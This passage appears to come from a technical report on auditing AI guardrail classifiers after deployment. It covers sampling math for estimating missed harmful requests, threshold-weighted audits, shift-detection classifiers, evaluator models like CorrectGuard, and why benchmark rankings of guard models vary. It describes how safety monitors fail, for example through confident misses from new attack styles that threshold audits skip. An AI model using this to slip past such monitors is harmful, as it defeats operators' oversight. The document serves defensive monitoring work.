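In the earlier invented example, a guardrail receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and blocks 980 of the harmful ones along with 9,990 harmless ones. If reviewers read a random sample of 500 blocked requests, they will find about 45 harmful ones. The operator can then estimate that about 9% of blocked requests are harmful, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

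The other 989,030 requests went through, including 20 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, which takes 83 hours at half a minute each. The chance that they find no harmful request at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{989{,}030}\right)^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Finding none rules out very little. If a share $r$ of the unblocked requests were harmful, the chance of finding none in 10,000 would be $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $r$ is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore still allows

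$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} \times 989{,}030 \approx 297 \text{ misses}, \qquad \text{false negative rate} \le \frac{297}{297 + 980} \approx 23\%$$

The true rate in this example is 2%.

With an audit of this size, reviewers can also overlook a serious decline. If the false negative rate rose fivefold to 10%, there would be 100 misses, and reviewers would still find none about 36% of the time. The number of harmful requests blocked would fall from 980 to 900, but the operator couldn't tell whether the guardrail was missing more attacks or people were sending fewer. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the original 20 misses, reviewers would have to read about 138,000 requests.

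### Reading more requests near the threshold

If most misses score just below the threshold, reviewers are more likely to find one by sampling more heavily from requests with those scores. Suppose 20,000 of the unblocked requests score in that range, including 18 of the 20 misses. If the reviewers read 5,000 of these requests and 5,000 of the remaining 969,030, their chance of finding at least one miss rises from 18% to more than 99%.

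The operator can't simply scale up the number of misses found, because the reviewers read a much larger share of one group than of the other. Each miss has to count for more if its chance of selection was smaller. If reviewers read $n_h$ of the $N_h$ requests in group $h$ and find $m_h$ misses, the estimated total is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h$$

A miss near the threshold counts as 4, and a miss anywhere else counts as about 194. Over many audits, the estimates average 20, the true number. Their standard deviation is about 21 misses, compared with 44 for the plain random audit. The same amount of reading therefore gives an estimate about twice as precise.

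The weighted audit works badly for confident misses, which are harmful requests that score far below the threshold. Suppose attackers adopt a new style that the guardrail doesn't recognise, which adds 80 confident misses. There are now 100 misses, 82 of them far below the threshold. The reviewers have a 65% chance of finding none of those 82, and they would then probably estimate about 18 misses, much as they did before the new attacks. With a plain random audit, the chance of finding none of them is only 43%. The weighted audit also gives a weaker guarantee, because even if the reviewers find no misses in the 5,000 low-scoring requests they check, there could still be about 580 among all the low-scoring requests.

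After a shift, a guardrail could realistically miss harmful requests with high confidence, since most guard models were very confident in the calibration tests by Liu and colleagues. An operator should therefore reserve much of the audit for low-scoring requests, or choose what to read using something other than the guardrail's score.

### Training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones

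An operator can check whether requests have changed without labeling them as harmful or harmless. The operator takes equal numbers of old and recent requests, trains a classifier to tell the two periods apart, and tests it on requests it wasn't trained on. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell old requests from recent ones, and an AUC near 1 means it nearly always can.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran this test on prompts they had used to train language models to refuse harmful requests. They turned each prompt into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the training prompts from three public test sets. The AUC was at least 0.964 for the test sets, compared with 0.503 when they tested one half of the training prompts against the other. The mix of subjects also differed, with malware and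 cyberattacks making up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts.

The comparison shows why a detected shift does not necessarily mean more errors, although it uses benchmarks and a model's own refusals rather than a guardrail's live traffic. The table lists each AUC next to the share of requests that got a harmful answer from three models after ordinary safety training.

| Test set | AUC against training prompts | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
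|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 15.6% | 45.9% | 2.1% |
| SorryBench | 0.978 | 28.9% | 35.2% | 17.8% |
| HEx-PHI | 0.964 | 22.1% | 33.3% | 10.9% |

AdvBench was the easiest set to distinguish from the training prompts, yet it was the set on which two of the three models did best and the third did worst.

For a guardrail, let $e(x)$ be 1 if it gives the wrong verdict on request $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the correct labels stay the same, then

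$$\text{change in error rate} = \sum_x \big[P_{\text{new}}(x) - P_{\text{old}}(x)\big]\, e(x)$$

The classifier test responds to any difference in the square brackets. If users start asking about a new film, the AUC may rise, but the error rate won't change if the guardrail handles those questions as well as it handled the old ones.

Errors can also increase while the AUC stays near 0.5. A policy shift changes the correct labels without changing the texts. A new kind of attack may be too rare to raise the AUC noticeably. If 0.1% of recent requests are completely new in style and the rest resemble the old ones, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of only $0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.5005$, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of ordinary size.

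The classifier's scores for individual requests may be more useful than its AUC. Reviewers can use them to find the requests least like the old ones, which may include harmful requests that the guardrail confidently passed and that an audit near its threshold would skip. Like the conformal alarms that Qian and colleagues tested, the scores only show that a request is unusual, so a person still has to decide whether the guardrail got it wrong.

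### Predicting when the guardrail is wrong

Some operators may not read users' requests at all, because contracts or privacy rules forbid it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose that a second model should judge the guardrail's verdicts instead. The researchers work at Microsoft, and their method treats the guardrail as a black box, so it needs only the verdicts and no scores:

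1. The operator runs the guardrail on public datasets with known labels and records whether each verdict was correct.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict whether a verdict is correct, given the request and the verdict.
3. The operator applies this second model, the evaluator, to live requests without anyone reading them.

If $\hat{y}$ is the guardrail's verdict and $y$ the correct label, the evaluator estimates $P(y = \hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y})$.

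Faulkner and colleagues used 13 datasets and left out one at a time, so they always tested the evaluator on an unfamiliar one. They used three open guard models as stand-ins for closed products. The simplest alternative to an evaluator is to assume every verdict is correct. This assumption is right as often as the guardrail is. The table gives the share of predictions that were correct, averaged over the left-out datasets.

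| Guardrail | Assuming every verdict is correct | GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | Fine-tuned Phi-4-14B | Small network reading text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

The best evaluator gained 26 points on the weakest guardrail but only 11 and 14 points on the two stronger ones. There is a simple reason to expect this. A request has only two possible labels, so predicting that the verdict "safe" is wrong amounts to labelling the request "unsafe". The evaluator is really a second guardrail, and

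$$\text{gain} = \text{evaluator's accuracy} - \text{guardrail's accuracy}$$

GPT-5.4 was right 79 to 84% of the time whichever guardrail it was checking, so there was less for it to correct when the guardrail was better. If a guardrail were right 90% of the time on these datasets, an evaluator that was right 83% of the time would do worse than assuming every verdict was correct. Three guardrails are too few to establish a smooth trend, though, and the gain was slightly larger for gpt-oss-safeguard than for the slightly less accurate Qwen3Guard.

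The results also varied by dataset. With Granite Guardian, two of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 improved on the guardrail in 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, which is the closest of the 13 to ordinary traffic because it consists of harmless requests. With Qwen3Guard, each of the three ways improved on the guardrail in only six to eight datasets. GPT-5.4 may also have been trained on some of these public datasets, an advantage it would not have on private requests.

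An evaluator can still help reviewers decide what to read. Based on the published averages for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best version of GPT-5.4 found 62% of the wrong verdicts and wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the correct ones. If those rates held for the 989,030 unblocked requests in the invented example, it would flag about 99,000 of them, including 12 of the 20 misses. Misses would be about six times as common among the flagged requests as among all unblocked requests, but still only about one in 8,000.

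The evaluators' scores can't be used to estimate the error rate itself. Prompted GPT-5.4 returned only verdicts, and for the other evaluators the average gap between the predicted chance of being correct and the actual share of correct verdicts was at least 20 percentage points. The scores were better at ranking verdicts. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could accept 24 to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, while the error rate across all verdicts was 33 to 44%. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which verdicts to send to a stronger automated check, not to measure accuracy.

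For cases where privacy rules keep even other models from reading the requests, the researchers tried an evaluator that reads only a noisy string of ones and zeros computed from each text. At the same 10% limit, it could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guardrails' verdicts.

### Why rankings change with the dataset

An operator who finds too many errors may want to switch to the guard model with the best published score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and ranks the models by F1 averaged equally across the datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produced the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, which makes several of the guard models. Artificial Analysis states that it worked independently.

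The three datasets contain very different mixtures of prompts. About 7% of the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts are toxic, and most of the rest are ordinary messages to a chatbot. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699 prompts, some synthetic and some written by people.

These mixtures alone can reverse a ranking of guards. Suppose guard A catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 10% of harmless ones, guard B catches 70% and blocks 2%, and these rates stay the same everywhere.

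| Requests | Share harmful | F1 of guard A | F1 of guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 44% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Live traffic | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Guard A does better on XSTest because that set has many harmful prompts. Guard B does better on the other two because harmless requests are so common there that false alarms matter more than misses. An average over several datasets therefore depends on which ones the testers choose. Artificial Analysis also plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts allowed, and concludes that no single guardrail is best. It suggests that a social platform should give more weight to avoiding false alarms, and a clinical tool to avoiding misses.

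Error rates also change from dataset to dataset. The most accurate model in Young's test ranked fifth on new prompts among the nine models with separate results for them. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B averages 84.3 on the leaderboard of GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets, but correctly classified only 58% of the requests that Faulkner and colleagues used, many of which contain prompt injections. The two scores may not use the same measure, but a gap this large suggests that the leaderboard would have poorly predicted the model's accuracy on those requests.

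One model's lead over another can vary just as much. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) reports that a 4B Qwen guard model missed 16% of unsafe content, while larger models such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed up to 75%. On Faulkner and colleagues' datasets, the 8B Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were almost level, missing 46% and 49% of harmful requests respectively.

A model can also gain or lose places in the ranking depending on how closely its policy happens to match what each dataset's annotators considered harmful. Artificial Analysis wrote separate broad policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which accept a policy from the operator, while models such as Llama Guard used their built-in rules. An operator would learn more from labelling a few hundred requests from its own traffic under its own policy than from the ranking.

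### What an operator can measure

Before deployment, the operator controls the test and knows the correct labels. The main risk is that the test leaves out conditions that will change later, so each measurement below varies a different condition.

| Before deployment | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Leave one dataset, product or customer out of training and test on it | Misses and false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of request |
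| Reword harmful requests, and add harmless ones in the same style | Verdicts that depend on wording instead of the aim |
| Give the same requests with two different policies | Verdicts that ignore the policy |
| Collect legitimate questions from specialists in the operator's field | False alarms on professional work |
| Pay people to attack the guardrail and let them learn from its responses | Misses that an adaptive attacker can find |

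After deployment, labels are scarce, and the operator has to decide which requests are worth reading.

| After deployment | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Review a random sample of blocked requests | False alarms |
| Review many allowed requests that scored near the threshold, and reweight | Narrow misses |
| Review a random sample of all allowed requests | Confident misses, if they are common enough |
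| Rerun a fixed set of labelled requests after every update | Errors that a change to the guardrail or the main model introduced |
| Train a classifier to tell this month's requests from last month's | None directly, but it points to new kinds of request that need labels |
| Check replies for harm, as in active monitoring | Misses that led to a harmful answer |

The random sample of allowed requests takes the longest of these to produce a useful estimate. If the operator in the invented example repeated the audit of 10,000 requests every month for a year, reviewers would find two or three misses. That would be enough to estimate the false negative rate at about 2%, with a standard error of a little over one percentage point. But a yearly average can hide a sudden rise in the last month, so the operator has to choose between a more precise estimate and an earlier warning.
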